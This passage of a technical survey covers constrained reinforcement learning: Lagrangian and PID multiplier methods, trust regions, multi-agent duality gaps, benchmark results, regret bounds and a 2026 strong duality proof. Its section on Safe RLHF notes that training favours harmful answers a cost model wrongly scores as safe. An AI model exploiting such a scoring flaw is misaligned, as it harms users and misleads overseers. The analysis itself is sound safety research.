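Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead accept the switching. They train one policy that takes the state and the multipliers as inputs. During training, the multipliers are random, and the agent learns the best behaviour for each combination. During operation, the third step of the loop continues indefinitely, and the policy responds to the current multipliers.

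They prove that the resulting run meets every limit with probability one and that its average reward is within $\eta B^2/2$ of the optimum, where $B$ bounds the constraint functions minus their thresholds. The theorem assumes that a strictly feasible policy exists and that the average over each block of steps is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run average. A variant replaces the second assumption with a suitable choice of block length. The one-way plant shows why some such condition is needed.

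The multiplier acts as memory because, if it never hits zero, it equals the step size times the accumulated shortfall. The agent therefore heads for R1 when it has neglected R1 for long enough. The policy is stationary in the enlarged state but not in the original one. For the two-way plant, the method would alternate between blocks of clean and dirty running, much as in Mannor and Tsitsiklis's schedule. With long blocks, it comes close to the gain of 1/2 that no stationary policy attains.

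In the patrol example, the trained policy changes its behaviour as soon as a multiplier passes 1. An ordinary primal-dual method, which has to relearn the behaviour each time, took about 8,000 more ten-step rollouts to switch, and the shortfall kept growing in the meantime. In a larger test, an agent on a square had to watch four regions for 20, 15, 10 and 5 per cent of its time, and it met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. That test had no reward besides these requirements, so it did not measure how close the method comes to an optimum.

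In their paper on state augmentation, Yu and colleagues add the accumulated violation to the state and penalise increases in it by a fixed rule. They do this because every change of $\lambda$ changes the reward and therefore all the values the agent has to estimate, which weakens the regret bounds for average rewards.

### Damping the oscillation

Many practitioners prefer to keep the ordinary loop and reduce its oscillations. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, treat $\lambda$ as the output of a controller. The usual update adds up past violations, which control engineers call integral control. It reacts late because $\lambda$ keeps rising until the cost is back at the limit. The penalty is therefore highest just as the violation ends, and the policy then becomes too cautious.

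Their analysis describes the learner's parameters $x$ by the equation

$$\ddot x+A\dot x+\alpha\,h(x)\nabla h(x)=0,$$

where $h$ is the violation, $\alpha$ is the learning rate of $\lambda$, and $A$ combines the curvatures of the objective and the constraint. This is the equation of an oscillator with damping $A$. If the learner could adjust the time fractions $q$ directly, reward and cost would both be linear, $A$ would be zero, and away from the edges of the flow polytope nothing would damp the swings. In a constrained MDP, then, oscillation is what one should expect.

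Stooke and colleagues add a term proportional to the current violation, and another that reacts when the cost is rising:

$$\lambda=\max\big(0,\ K_P\Delta+K_I I+K_D\,\partial\big).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the current violation, $I$ is the accumulated violation, and $\partial$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. The proportional term adds $\beta_P\nabla h\nabla h^\top$ to the damping, where $\beta_P>0$ is the term's strength, and leaves the solution unchanged. The derivative term can raise $\lambda$ before the cost reaches its limit. Setting $K_P=K_D=0$ recovers the ordinary loop.

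The tests used Safety Gym, where simulated robots reach goals among hazards. On four tasks, with four runs per setting, the proportional term reduced the total violation during training for all but the fastest integral rates. A very fast integral rate also removed the oscillation, but it made the penalty swing between extremes and lowered the reward.

PID control does not always outperform the ordinary multiplier. *Saute RL* (2022) compared several methods on similar tasks and found no significant difference between the two, even after much tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the PID controller with one that also estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and shows that the PID and ordinary updates have the form of special cases of its own. It reports better results than both, but only in simulation.

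### Trust regions

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, aims to stay near the limit throughout training. It restricts each update to a small change in the policy, within a "trust region". It then uses a bound on how much the returns of two similar policies can differ to predict the new policy's cost before the agent tries it. As Stooke and colleagues describe it, CPO nearly guarantees that the constraint is satisfied at every iteration, whereas the primal-dual loop gives no guarantee for the policies it produces during training. But CPO needs a projection step with a slow line search.

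The bound behind CPO is uninformative for long-run averages because it grows without limit as $\beta$ tends to 1. Zhang and Ross replaced it, for unconstrained problems, with a bound that depends on how quickly the effect of the chain's starting state fades. Agnihotri and colleagues extended this approach to average costs in ACPO, the average-reward counterpart of CPO.

A limit on the size of a policy update controls the average cost only if the chain recovers quickly enough from unsafe states. Suppose there are two states, one safe and one unsafe. Under some policy, the process leaves the safe state with probability 0.01 per step and returns from the unsafe state with probability $\rho$. The agent then spends a share $0.01/(0.01+\rho)$ of its time in the unsafe state, which is 2 per cent for $\rho=0.5$ but 91 per cent for $\rho=0.001$. A policy that never leaves the safe state differs from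 this one by only 0.01 in its action probabilities.

### When several agents share a constraint

With several agents, strong duality can fail even when each makes only one decision. Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, proved this for potential games, in which one function tracks how much any agent gains by changing its own policy. The simplest potential games are those in which all agents share a single reward.

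Suppose two cranes can lift a beam together. If both lift, the reward and the cost are both 1. If only one lifts, the reward is 0 but the cost is still 1. If neither lifts, both are 0. The expected cost must not exceed 1/2. A single controller would toss a fair coin to decide whether to use both cranes or neither, for an expected reward of 1/2. The minimum value of the dual function is also 1/2, attained at $\lambda=1$.

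But the operators choose independently. If each lifts with probability $p$, the cost limit requires $(1-p)^2\ge1/2$, so $p$ is at most about 0.293, and both lift with probability at most 0.086. Unequal probabilities do worse. The duality gap is about 0.414, even though never lifting meets the limit with a margin of 1/2.

As in the one-way plant, the gap arises because the agents can't produce the mixtures that the dual function relies on. Here, a coin flip that both operators can see would remove it. Alatur and colleagues point out that Lagrangian methods had performed well in experiments on cooperative games of this kind, but that the dual solution may be unsafe. In their algorithm, the agents take turns solving a constrained problem while the others keep their policies fixed, so the joint policy stays within the limits throughout.

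### Benchmarks since 2022

*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) describes Lagrangian methods as dominant among safe reinforcement learning algorithms that don't learn a model of their environment. Benchmarks broadly support their use. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms matched or outperformed CPO. *GUARD* (2023), a benchmark with several kinds of robot, also ranked Lagrangian methods first for safety. The CPO family kept more of the reward but was less safe, especially on complicated robots. Results varied by robot, however, and Lagrangian methods had trouble earning reward with robot arms.

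A good rank doesn't imply that individual runs are safe. In one driving task, *Saute RL* gives the following safety costs per episode during training:

| Method | Mean | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| Ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Saute RL | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The first four rows have similar means. The PID multiplier has the lowest mean of the four but the worst 99th percentile, which a constraint on an expectation permits. Saute RL targets the stricter requirement that the limit hold with probability one. It adds the remaining budget to the state and makes the reward prohibitively low once the budget is gone.

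Researchers still choose the range of the multiplier $\lambda$ by trial and error. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates $\lambda$ while the trained agent is running and caps it separately for each task. The cap is the largest tested value up to which the agent keeps at least 75 per cent of its unpenalised return. It was 1 in a small grid world, 10 for two of the robot tasks and 30 for two others. With a cap of 30 in the grid world, the agent could have lost most of its reward.

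### Language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applies the Lagrangian method to a language model. It learns a reward model for $r$ from people's judgements of helpfulness, and a cost model for the constraint from their judgements of harm. It trains the language model on the reward minus $\lambda$ times the cost, and raises $\lambda$ when the average cost is too high.

From the point of view of duality, this is an easy case. If we treat a prompt as the state and a whole answer as the action, the answer has no influence on the next prompt, so recurrent classes cause no trouble. Mixtures of policies are available too, because a language model chooses its answers at random anyway. In addition, training of this kind usually includes a penalty of strength $\tau$ for departing from a reference model $\pi_0$. For each $\lambda$ there is then exactly one best policy,

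$$\pi_\lambda(y|x)\ \propto\ \pi_0(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{cost}(x,y)}{\tau}\Big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ the answer. So, unlike for the transmitter without its entropy bonus, the right multiplier determines the right policy, at least for a network that could represent it exactly.

The harder problem is that the limit applies to the cost model's score, so training favours any harmful answer that the model wrongly scores as safe. A larger $\lambda$ doesn't help with such answers, because it only multiplies a score that is already too low. The limit is also an average over prompts, so many harmless answers can offset a few very harmful ones.

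## Learning an unknown model under a constraint: regret bounds since 2020

A Lagrangian method that eventually finds the right policy may first lose a lot of reward and exceed the safety limit many times. Those early steps matter if the agent learns while running a real network or plant. Since 2020, several groups have proved bounds on how fast the losses grow when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities. The bounds depend heavily on how the model's states connect.

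### Regret and violation

Suppose the agent acts for $T$ steps without a reset. Its regret and its constraint violation are

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(J_r^*-r(s_t,a_t)\big),\qquad \text{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(b-g(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

If both grow more slowly than $T$, the agent's average reward is at least the constrained optimum in the long run, and it meets the limit. The growth rate determines how long this takes. A regret of $\sqrt T$ is an average loss of $1/\sqrt T$ per step, so the agent needs a million steps to bring the average loss down to 0.001. At a rate of $T^{2/3}$ it needs a billion steps, and at $T^{3/4}$ a trillion. (These figures, like all the rates below, leave out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the model.)

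Regret and constraint violation mean little separately. In *Learning in Markov Decision Processes under Constraints*, Singh, Gupta and Shroff (2020) combined the regret and the violation of each constraint into a "regret vector", and showed that an agent can make its reward regret arbitrarily small by accepting larger violations. In the example of the machine with a limit on breakdowns, an operator who always runs it hard earns 2/3 per step, while the constrained optimum is 0.6. After 15,000 steps, his regret is −1,000 and his violation is 2,000.

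Both sums are signed, so safe steps offset unsafe ones. In the transmitter's four-round cycle, for example, the three low-power rounds cancel the violation of 0.75 from the high-power round.

A stricter measure, hard violation, adds up only the positive shortfalls of the policies that the learner uses:

$$\sum_{k}\max\big(0,\ b-J_g^{\pi_k}\big).$$

For the transmitter, this sum grows by 0.75 in every cycle. The optimal policy, which uses high power with probability 1/4, has zero hard violation because the measure uses each policy's expected average, not its individual random choices.

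Work on hard violation has mostly used finite-horizon problems, where the process restarts after each episode. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2024), in *Towards Achieving Sub-linear Regret and Hard Constraint Violation in Model-free RL*, proved that an algorithm can keep both regret and hard violation to order $\sqrt K$ over $K$ episodes. Their algorithm searches for a suitable multiplier within every episode instead of updating it once at the end, as is usual. Bounds for average rewards generally use the signed sum of violations, so "zero violation" in these bounds does not mean that every step, or even every policy, was safe.

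### Optimism within a limit

A standard way to learn without a constraint is optimism. For each state and action, the agent keeps a set of transition probabilities that fit its observations. It then follows the policy that would be best in the most favourable model from this set. If the real model is about as good, the agent earns a high reward, and if it is worse, the agent collects data that reveal the difference.

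Singh and colleagues give a two-state example in which this fails under a constraint. State 2 has reward 1 and cost 1 per step, and state 1 has neither. One action in state 1 leads to state 2 with an unknown probability $\theta$ above 0.5. All other transition probabilities are 0.5. An optimistic agent settles on the action with probability $\theta$, because it leads to the reward more often, and then spends a fraction $2\theta/(1+2\theta)$ of its time in state 2. For $\theta=0.75$ its average cost is therefore 0.6 per step, which permanently exceeds a budget of 0.55.

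Their remedy is to choose the model and the policy together, so that the policy meets the limit in the chosen model. This may look like a hard problem, since the model's probabilities multiply the policy's. But it becomes a linear programme if the unknowns are the fractions of time $q(s,a,s')$ spent in $s$, taking action $a$ and moving to $s'$. With $q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}q(s,a,s')$, the condition that the model fits the data is

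$$\big|\,q(s,a,s')-\hat P(s'|s,a)\,q(s,a)\,\big|\ \le\ \epsilon(s,a)\,q(s,a),$$

where $\hat P$ contains the observed frequencies and $\epsilon(s,a)$ is the remaining uncertainty. Both sides are linear in the unknowns.

An older approach chose policies as if the current estimates were correct. Singh and colleagues point out that the estimated model may have no policy that meets the limit, possibly for a long time, which leaves the agent without a plan. Using a set of models avoids this because the set contains the true model with high probability, and some policy meets the limit in the true model. Their analysis therefore doesn't need the Slater condition.

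They proved that the expected regret and the expected violation of each constraint grow at most like $T^{2/3}$. They also proved a lower bound of order $\sqrt T$ on a weighted sum of the regret and the violations, so no algorithm can keep both below that order. They call their models unichain, but later papers call them ergodic, which is more accurate because the analysis also assumes that every policy reaches every state in finite expected time and that its state distribution converges.

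### Why the span gets out of control

The gap between $T^{2/3}$ and $\sqrt T$ comes from the span of the bias, which is the largest difference in value between two states, because the effect of an error in the model depends on that difference. If one state is worth 49 more than another, an error of 0.01 in the probability of moving between them changes the estimated value by 0.49.

Without a constraint, an optimal policy's span is at most the diameter $D$, the expected travel time between the two states that are furthest apart by the fastest route. If the span were larger, an agent in the worst state could do better by travelling to the best one, since no step earns more than 1 and the trip therefore loses at most $D$ in reward. The same argument works for the optimistic model.

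It relies on the agent being free to take the more valuable action, which a constraint may prevent. The optimal rule for the machine, for example, runs it hard with probability 3/8 and has gain 0.6. A breakdown lowers the value by 0.6, because a repair step earns nothing. Counting reward only, running hard is then worth $1-0.5\times0.6=0.7$, and running gently is worth $0.6-0.1\times0.6=0.54$. Always choosing the more valuable action would mean always running hard, which exceeds the limit, so the optimal rule chooses the *less* valuable action with probability 5/8.

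The two-way plant shows how this affects the span. Suppose the manager converts a clean plant with probability 1/100 each day and a dirty one with probability 1/98. The plant then runs clean exactly half the time, as the limit requires, and earns about 0.49 per day. Starting dirty is worth about 49 more than starting clean, even though a conversion takes only one day. The manager could collect those 49 units by converting a clean plant immediately, but doing so every time would violate the limit. As the conversion probabilities shrink, the gain approaches 1/2 and the span grows without bound.

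Chen, Jain and Luo (2022), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes with Constraints*, found that Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal had overlooked this point in two 2021 preprints. In one, they claimed that no stationary policy has a span above the diameter, but the plant is a counterexample, since its diameter is 1. In the other, they applied the unconstrained argument to policies computed under constraints. Agarwal, Bai and Aggarwal (2022), in *Regret guarantees for model-based reinforcement learning with long-term average constraints*, treat ergodic models, in which the mixing time can replace the diameter.

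### Ergodic models

In an ergodic model, every policy keeps visiting every state, so the agent explores whichever policy it follows. The mixing time $t_{\text{mix}}$ is the number of steps after which the state distribution is close to its long-run value, under any policy and from any starting state. The span of every policy's bias is at most a constant times $t_{\text{mix}}$. The hitting time $t_{\text{hit}}$ is the inverse of the smallest share of time that any policy spends in any state.

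Chen and colleagues used this to improve on the result of Singh and colleagues. Their algorithm is a version of the primal-dual loop that runs one policy for an episode of roughly $t_{\text{mix}}t_{\text{hit}}$ steps and estimates from that episode how good each action is for the combined reward. It then shifts the policy slightly towards the better actions and adjusts the multiplier. The shifts have to be small because each one also changes the biases, which adds to the regret.

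The regret grows like $\sqrt T$, and the violation stays below a constant because the algorithm deliberately tightens the constraint by some $\varepsilon$. This lowers the optimal reward per step by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the Slater margin. The bound follows from mixing the optimal occupation measure with that of a policy that has margin $\gamma$, giving the latter weight $\varepsilon/\gamma$. The mixture has a margin of at least $\varepsilon$, and its reward is lower by at most $\varepsilon/\gamma$.

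With $\varepsilon$ of order $1/\sqrt T$, the tightening adds about $\sqrt T$ to the regret and removes about $\sqrt T$ from the violation, enough to cancel the violation the agent accumulates while learning. For the machine, where the constraint's Lagrange multiplier is 0.5, a margin of 0.001 over a million steps reduces total reward by about 500 units and offsets 1,000 units of violation.

However, the constant contains the term $t_{\text{mix}}^5\,t_{\text{hit}}^3\,S/\gamma^2$, where $S$ is the number of states. With 10 states, a mixing time of 10, a hitting time of 20 and a margin of 0.1, this term alone is 800 billion. Since the violation can never exceed the number of steps, the bound is uninformative for at least that many steps. The algorithm also requires the mixing time, the hitting time and the safe policy's average cost as inputs, though not the safe policy itself.

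### Cutting time into episodes

Weakly communicating models have no common bound on the spans of all their policies, as in the plant example, and nobody has found a way to estimate a policy's bias accurately from a single stretch of experience. For these models, Chen and colleagues use a finite-horizon approximation. They cut the $T$ steps into $K=T/H$ episodes of length $H$ and plan each one as a separate $H$-step problem. The real process doesn't restart, so each episode begins in the state where the last one ended. This approximation had already worked for unconstrained problems in *Learning Infinite-horizon Average-reward MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (2020).

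Within an episode, the policy may depend on the step number as well as the state. The achievable set of the $H$-step problem is then a polytope, regardless of how the states connect. The problem can be solved by linear programming, and strong duality holds for each episode, so the finite-horizon approximation does not require strong duality for the average-reward problem.

The price is that an $H$-step total is not exactly $H$ times the gain. Suppose a stationary policy has the same gain $J$ from every start state. Its bias $v$ satisfies

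$$J+v(s)=\mathbb E\big[r(s,a)+v(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Adding this up along $H$ steps, the intermediate biases cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}r(s_t,a_t)\Big]=HJ+v(s_1)-\mathbb E\big[v(s_{H+1})\big].$$

For any $H$, the total therefore differs from $HJ$ by at most the span of $v$. The chain A → B ⇄ C from the first section has gain 1/2 and span 1. Over two steps from A, the total reward is 0 and $HJ$ is 1, so the difference equals the span.

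By the same lemma, the expected total of $g$ over an episode under an optimal stationary policy may fall short of $Hb$ by up to the span of the policy's bias for $g$. Chen and colleagues therefore only require this total to be at least $Hb$ minus the span, so that the optimal policy remains a candidate in every episode. At the start of each episode, the agent solves an optimistic linear programme of the kind described above, with separate unknowns for each step, and follows the resulting policy for $H$ steps.

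The programme allows the transition probabilities to differ from step to step, although the real ones do not. Requiring them to be the same at every step would make the problem nonconvex.

The episode length $H$ has to balance two losses. Each of the $T/H$ episodes can lose one span because of the short horizon, which favours long episodes. But the reward still to come in an episode can differ by up to $H$ between states, so errors in the estimated model cost more in long episodes. In total, the regret is about

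$$\frac TH\,\text{sp}(v_r^*)\;+\;\sqrt{S^2A\,HT},$$

where $v_r^*$ is the bias of the optimal policy, sp is its span, and $S$ and $A$ count the states and actions. Setting $H=(T/S^2A)^{1/3}$ makes both terms proportional to $(S^2A)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$. The violation has the same form, with the span for $g$. If we ignore $S$ and $A$, a million steps call for episodes of length 100, and each term is then about 10,000.

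Chen and colleagues also give a method that reaches $\sqrt T$. It adds to the programme the condition that the values of the states at each step differ by at most twice the optimal policy's span. Errors in the model then contribute regret in proportion to the span instead of $H$, so the episodes can have a length of order $\sqrt T$, which reduces the first term to $\sqrt T$ as well. But the values depend on the policy and the model through products and ratios of the unknowns, so the set of permitted solutions is no longer convex, and nobody knows how to solve the problem efficiently.

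Both methods need the optimal policy's spans as inputs, and both proofs compare the learner with an optimal stationary policy whose gains are the same from every starting state. Chen and colleagues present it as known that weakly communicating models have such a policy, but the two-way plant is a counterexample when there is a constraint. Yu and colleagues instead assume that such a policy exists.

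The efficient method can work even where the assumption fails. Suppose the plant starts clean, each episode lasts 100 days, and the programme may fall one clean day short per episode. The best plan is 49 clean days, one day of conversion and 50 dirty days. The next episode starts dirty, so the plan runs in reverse. The plant earns 1/2 per day on average, which no stationary policy within the limit achieves, and falls one clean day short every 100 days.

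For moderate $T$, though, the allowance in each episode can be too large. In simulations over 32,000 steps, Yu and colleagues found that the efficient method of Chen and colleagues had negative regret and a violation that grew linearly. One possible reason is that the formula for $H$ gives short episodes. With 10 states and 2 actions, they last six steps, so a span of 1 loosens the limit by 1/6 per step. Since $H$ is fixed at the start, this allowance adds up at a constant rate throughout the run. The $T^{2/3}$ bound describes growth across runs planned from the start for longer $T$, which use longer episodes.

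### Too many states to count

All of these bounds grow with the number of states, which is useless for a sensor whose battery level is a continuous quantity. Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Sub-linear Regret in Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDP*, describe each pair of state and action by a vector $\phi(s,a)$ of $d$ known features, and assume that the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in them:

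$$r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_r,\qquad g(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta_g,\qquad P(s'|s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s').$$

The agent does not know the vectors $\theta_r$, $\theta_g$ and $\mu(s')$. Because the model is linear in the features, the action values are too. The agent can therefore estimate them by regression without a table of states, and the regret depends on $d$ instead of $S$.

Their efficient algorithm combines the finite-horizon approximation with the primal-dual loop. It estimates separate values for $r$ and $g$ and chooses actions by a softmax rule, which gives actions with a higher combined value a higher probability. The proof has to control the errors of all policies that the algorithm might use, so it requires the values to change smoothly with the estimates. A simpler greedy rule could break this smoothness, because a tiny change in the estimates can switch it to another action.

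The short horizon again adds a loss of about $T/H$, but the learning loss is $\sqrt{d^3H^2T}$, which grows in proportion to $H$ rather than $\sqrt H$. Balancing the two losses gives $H=T^{1/4}/d^{3/4}$, and regret and violation are then both of order $(dT)^{3/4}$. This improved on the $T^{5/6}$ bound known for model-free methods with finitely many states, which had required stronger assumptions.

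A second algorithm does not use episodes and searches for a softmax policy, a gain and a bias that satisfy the equation for $J+v(s)$ above and fit the data. Its regret and violation are of order $\sqrt{d^3T}$ if the optimal policy is a softmax policy in the features. But as with the span conditions of Chen and colleagues, nobody knows how to solve the optimisation problem efficiently.

Ghosh and colleagues obtained $\sqrt T$ regret with an efficient algorithm only by assuming that every policy mixes quickly and explores all directions of the feature space, which is close to assuming ergodicity. Under these assumptions, slightly tightening the constraint limit also reduces the violation to zero for large $T$. Without them, the best rates for efficient algorithms before 2026 were $T^{2/3}$ for finitely many states and $T^{3/4}$ for linear features.

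### Averages over models and over policies

Posterior sampling also reaches $\sqrt T$, but with a weaker kind of guarantee. The agent starts with a probability distribution over possible models and updates it with data. From time to time it draws a model from this distribution and follows the policy that is optimal for that model. Provodin, Kaptein and Pechenizkiy (2024), in *Efficient Exploration In Average-reward Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, proved a bound of $DS\sqrt{AT}$ for each cost component in communicating models, where every state can reach every other. The bound is Bayesian, meaning that it averages over models drawn from the initial distribution, so losses could be much larger in a particular model to which that distribution gives low probability. The result also requires the initial distribution to include only models whose diameter is below a fixed bound.

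Neural network policies are usually functions of adjustable parameters $\theta$. Bai, Mondal and Aggarwal (2024), in *Learning General Parameterized Policies for Infinite Horizon Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, gave the first regret and violation bounds for such policies with average rewards. Their primal-dual method adjusts $\theta$ along an estimated gradient and, for an ergodic model, has regret and violation bounds of order $T^{4/5}$.

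Xu and colleagues improved the rate to $\sqrt T$ in 2025 with an actor-critic method, again for ergodic models. Satheesh and Aggarwal (2026), in *Regret Analysis of Unichain Average Reward Constrained MDPs*, then proved the same rate for unichain models, which may have transient states. Their violation bound applies to the summed average costs of the successive policies, not to the costs the agent actually incurs.

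The rates of Bai and colleagues and of Satheesh and Aggarwal also omit an error term for policies that the network can't represent, and this term can grow linearly with $T$. If the best policy the network can represent earns 0.01 less per step than the true optimum, a learner that satisfies the constraint has a regret of at least about 10,000 after a million steps, whether the other terms grow like $\sqrt T$ or $T^{4/5}$.

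### The cost of a policy that is certain to comply

Regret includes the cost of travelling to the states that the agent needs to learn about. With a simulator, one can instead sample the next state from any state and action directly, and ask how many samples it takes to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the constrained optimum. Wei, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs*, give two answers. Let $\sigma$ be a bound on the span and $B$ a bound on the time spent in transient states. Then their algorithm needs about

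$$\frac{SA(B+\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2}\ \text{ samples if small violations are allowed,}\qquad \frac{SA(B+\sigma)}{\varepsilon^2\gamma^2}\ \text{ if they are not.}$$

With a Slater margin of $\gamma = 0.1$, strict compliance takes a hundred times as many samples. The safety margin in the ergodic algorithm suggests why. To be sure of meeting the limit, a learner has to aim for a tighter limit, and tightening it by $\delta$ can reduce the reward by $\delta/\gamma$. Losing at most $\varepsilon$ therefore requires an accuracy of about $\varepsilon\gamma$, and the number of samples grows with the inverse square of the accuracy. Wei and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound for strict compliance, so no algorithm can remove the factor $1/\gamma^2$ in general.

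The table lists the regret results, with "weakly communicating" standing for the assumption that an optimal stationary policy with constant gains exists as well.

| Work | Assumption | Method | Regret | Violation | Efficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | Unichain, in effect ergodic | Optimistic linear programme | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Ergodic | Posterior sampling (Bayesian) | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |
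| Chen and colleagues | Ergodic | Primal-dual policy updates | $\sqrt T$ | Constant | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating | Linear programme on episodes | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Weakly communicating | The same with span conditions | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Weakly communicating, linear features | Primal-dual loop on episodes | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | Yes |
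| Ghosh and colleagues | Weakly communicating, linear features, softmax optimum | Fixed-point search | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | No |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Fast mixing, linear features | Primal-dual policy updates | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |
| Provodin and colleagues | Communicating | Posterior sampling (Bayesian) | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues | Ergodic, general policies | Primal-dual policy gradient | $T^{4/5}$ | $T^{4/5}$ | Yes |
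| Xu and colleagues | Ergodic, general policies | Primal-dual actor-critic | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |
| Satheesh and Aggarwal | Unichain, general policies | Primal-dual actor-critic | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | Yes |

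## The 2026 proof of strong duality for weakly communicating models

The efficient algorithms for weakly communicating models cut time into episodes and relied on duality only inside each episode. In a preprint of May 2026, Yu and colleagues proved strong duality for the long-run problem itself. Their theorem covers models with finitely many states and actions, one constraint and any start state $s_1$. If the model is weakly communicating and some stationary policy meets the constraint, then some $\lambda^*\ge0$ minimises the dual function, and

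$$\sup_{\pi:\ J_g^{\pi}(s_1)\ge b} J_r^{\pi}(s_1)\;=\;D(\lambda^*)\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}D(\lambda),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over stationary policies only, both on the left and inside $D$. The left side is a supremum, which stationary policies may approach without attaining, as in the two-way plant. No policy has to meet the constraint with a margin, so the theorem does not need the Slater condition.

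In a unichain model, strong duality follows directly from linear programming duality, because stationary policies achieve every point of the flow polytope $\mathcal P$. In a weakly communicating model, the set that stationary policies achieve from $s_1$, written $\widehat{\mathcal P}(s_1)$, may omit some points of $\mathcal P$ and so may not be convex. Linear programming duality therefore does not apply to it directly. The proof shows that leaving out these points changes neither the constrained optimum nor the dual function.

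### The points that stationary policies always reach

The geometric part of the proof is a lemma about two kinds of point. A point $q$ lies in the relative interior of $\mathcal P$ if somebody who walks in a straight line from any other point of $\mathcal P$ to $q$ can go a little further without leaving $\mathcal P$. An extreme point, or corner, is one that does not lie strictly between two others. According to the lemma, stationary policies achieve all points of both kinds, whatever the start state. They never achieve anything outside $\mathcal P$, because the balance equations hold for every policy. The lemma leaves open what happens on the rest of the boundary, and there the start state can matter. Consider again the agent that patrols three places,

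↻ R1 ⇄ R0 ⇄ R2 ↻,

and cannot stay in R0. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the fractions of time it spends staying in R1 and in R2. Moves from R0 to R1 take up the same fraction of time as moves back, say $y_1$, and $y_2$ is the corresponding fraction for R2. The flow polytope consists of all non-negative solutions of

$$x_1+x_2+2y_1+2y_2=1,$$

which form a tetrahedron. Its corners are "stay in R1", "stay in R2", "shuttle between R0 and R1" and "shuttle between R0 and R2".

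On the edge between "stay in R1" and "stay in R2", the agent spends no time moving. If it starts in R0, a stationary policy can produce any point on this edge, because the agent can move to R1 or R2 with the desired probabilities and stay there. If it starts in R1, no stationary policy can produce the points strictly between the two corners, because the agent either never leaves R1, keeps coming back and so spends time moving, or ends up somewhere else for good. So $\widehat{\mathcal P}(\text{R0})$ contains an edge that $\widehat{\mathcal P}(\text{R1})$ lacks. Stationary policies cannot produce some other parts of the boundary from any starting state. For instance, an agent that shuttles between R0 and R2 under such a policy cannot also spend half its time staying in R1.

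To prove the lemma for interior points, Yu and colleagues first describe them by their positive entries. A point $q$ is interior exactly when $q(s,a)>0$ for every pair $(s,a)$ that has a positive entry somewhere in $\mathcal P$. Suppose $q$ is interior and another point $y$ has $y(s,a)>0$. Walking from $y$ to $q$ and slightly beyond leads to $q+\delta(q-y)$ for some $\delta>0$. This point is still in $\mathcal P$, so its entries are non-negative, and therefore

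$$q(s,a)\ \ge\ \frac{\delta}{1+\delta}\,y(s,a)\ >\ 0.$$

Conversely, suppose $q$ is positive wherever any point of $\mathcal P$ is. A small enough step beyond $q$ keeps those entries positive, leaves the others at zero, and preserves the balance equations because they are linear.

Given an interior $q$, we define the policy as in the unichain case, $\pi(a|s)=q(s,a)/\sum_{a'}q(s,a')$. The times $m(s)=\sum_a q(s,a)$ again form a stationary distribution of the chain under $\pi$. The unichain assumption guaranteed that this distribution was unique, but here uniqueness has to follow from $q$ being interior.

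By the definition of weak communication, some policy $\check\pi$ has a set $C$ of states as its only recurrent class, and all states outside $C$ are transient under every policy. The occupation measure of $\check\pi$ lies in $\mathcal P$ and is positive for every action that $\check\pi$ uses in $C$. Since $q$ is interior, it is also positive for these actions, so $\pi$ uses them too. Therefore $\pi$ can follow every path between two states of $C$ that $\check\pi$ can follow.

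We still have to show that $\pi$ never leaves $C$. The states outside $C$ are transient, and a recurrent state never leads to a transient one. If $\pi$ could leave $C$ from some state, that state would therefore be transient, and so would the rest of $C$, because every state of $C$ leads to it. But a finite chain must have a recurrent state, so $\pi$ never leaves $C$. Hence $C$ is the only recurrent class under $\pi$, the stationary distribution is unique, and $\pi$ produces $q$ from every starting state.

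The interior of $\mathcal P$ therefore consists exactly of the occupation measures of policies that use every action in every state of $C$. Such a policy can't trap the process in part of $C$.

Each corner $q^*$ of $\mathcal P$ is the occupation measure of a deterministic policy started from $s_1$. To prove this, let $\ell$ be a reward function that only $q^*$ maximizes over $\mathcal P$, which exists because $q^*$ is a corner of a polytope. Stationary policies achieve the interior points, and these come arbitrarily close to $q^*$, so the supremum of the gain over stationary policies is $\ell^\top q^*$. Maximizing this gain is an unconstrained problem, so some deterministic policy attains the supremum from $s_1$. The occupation measure of that policy lies in $\mathcal P$ and has the value $\ell^\top q^*$, so it must be $q^*$.

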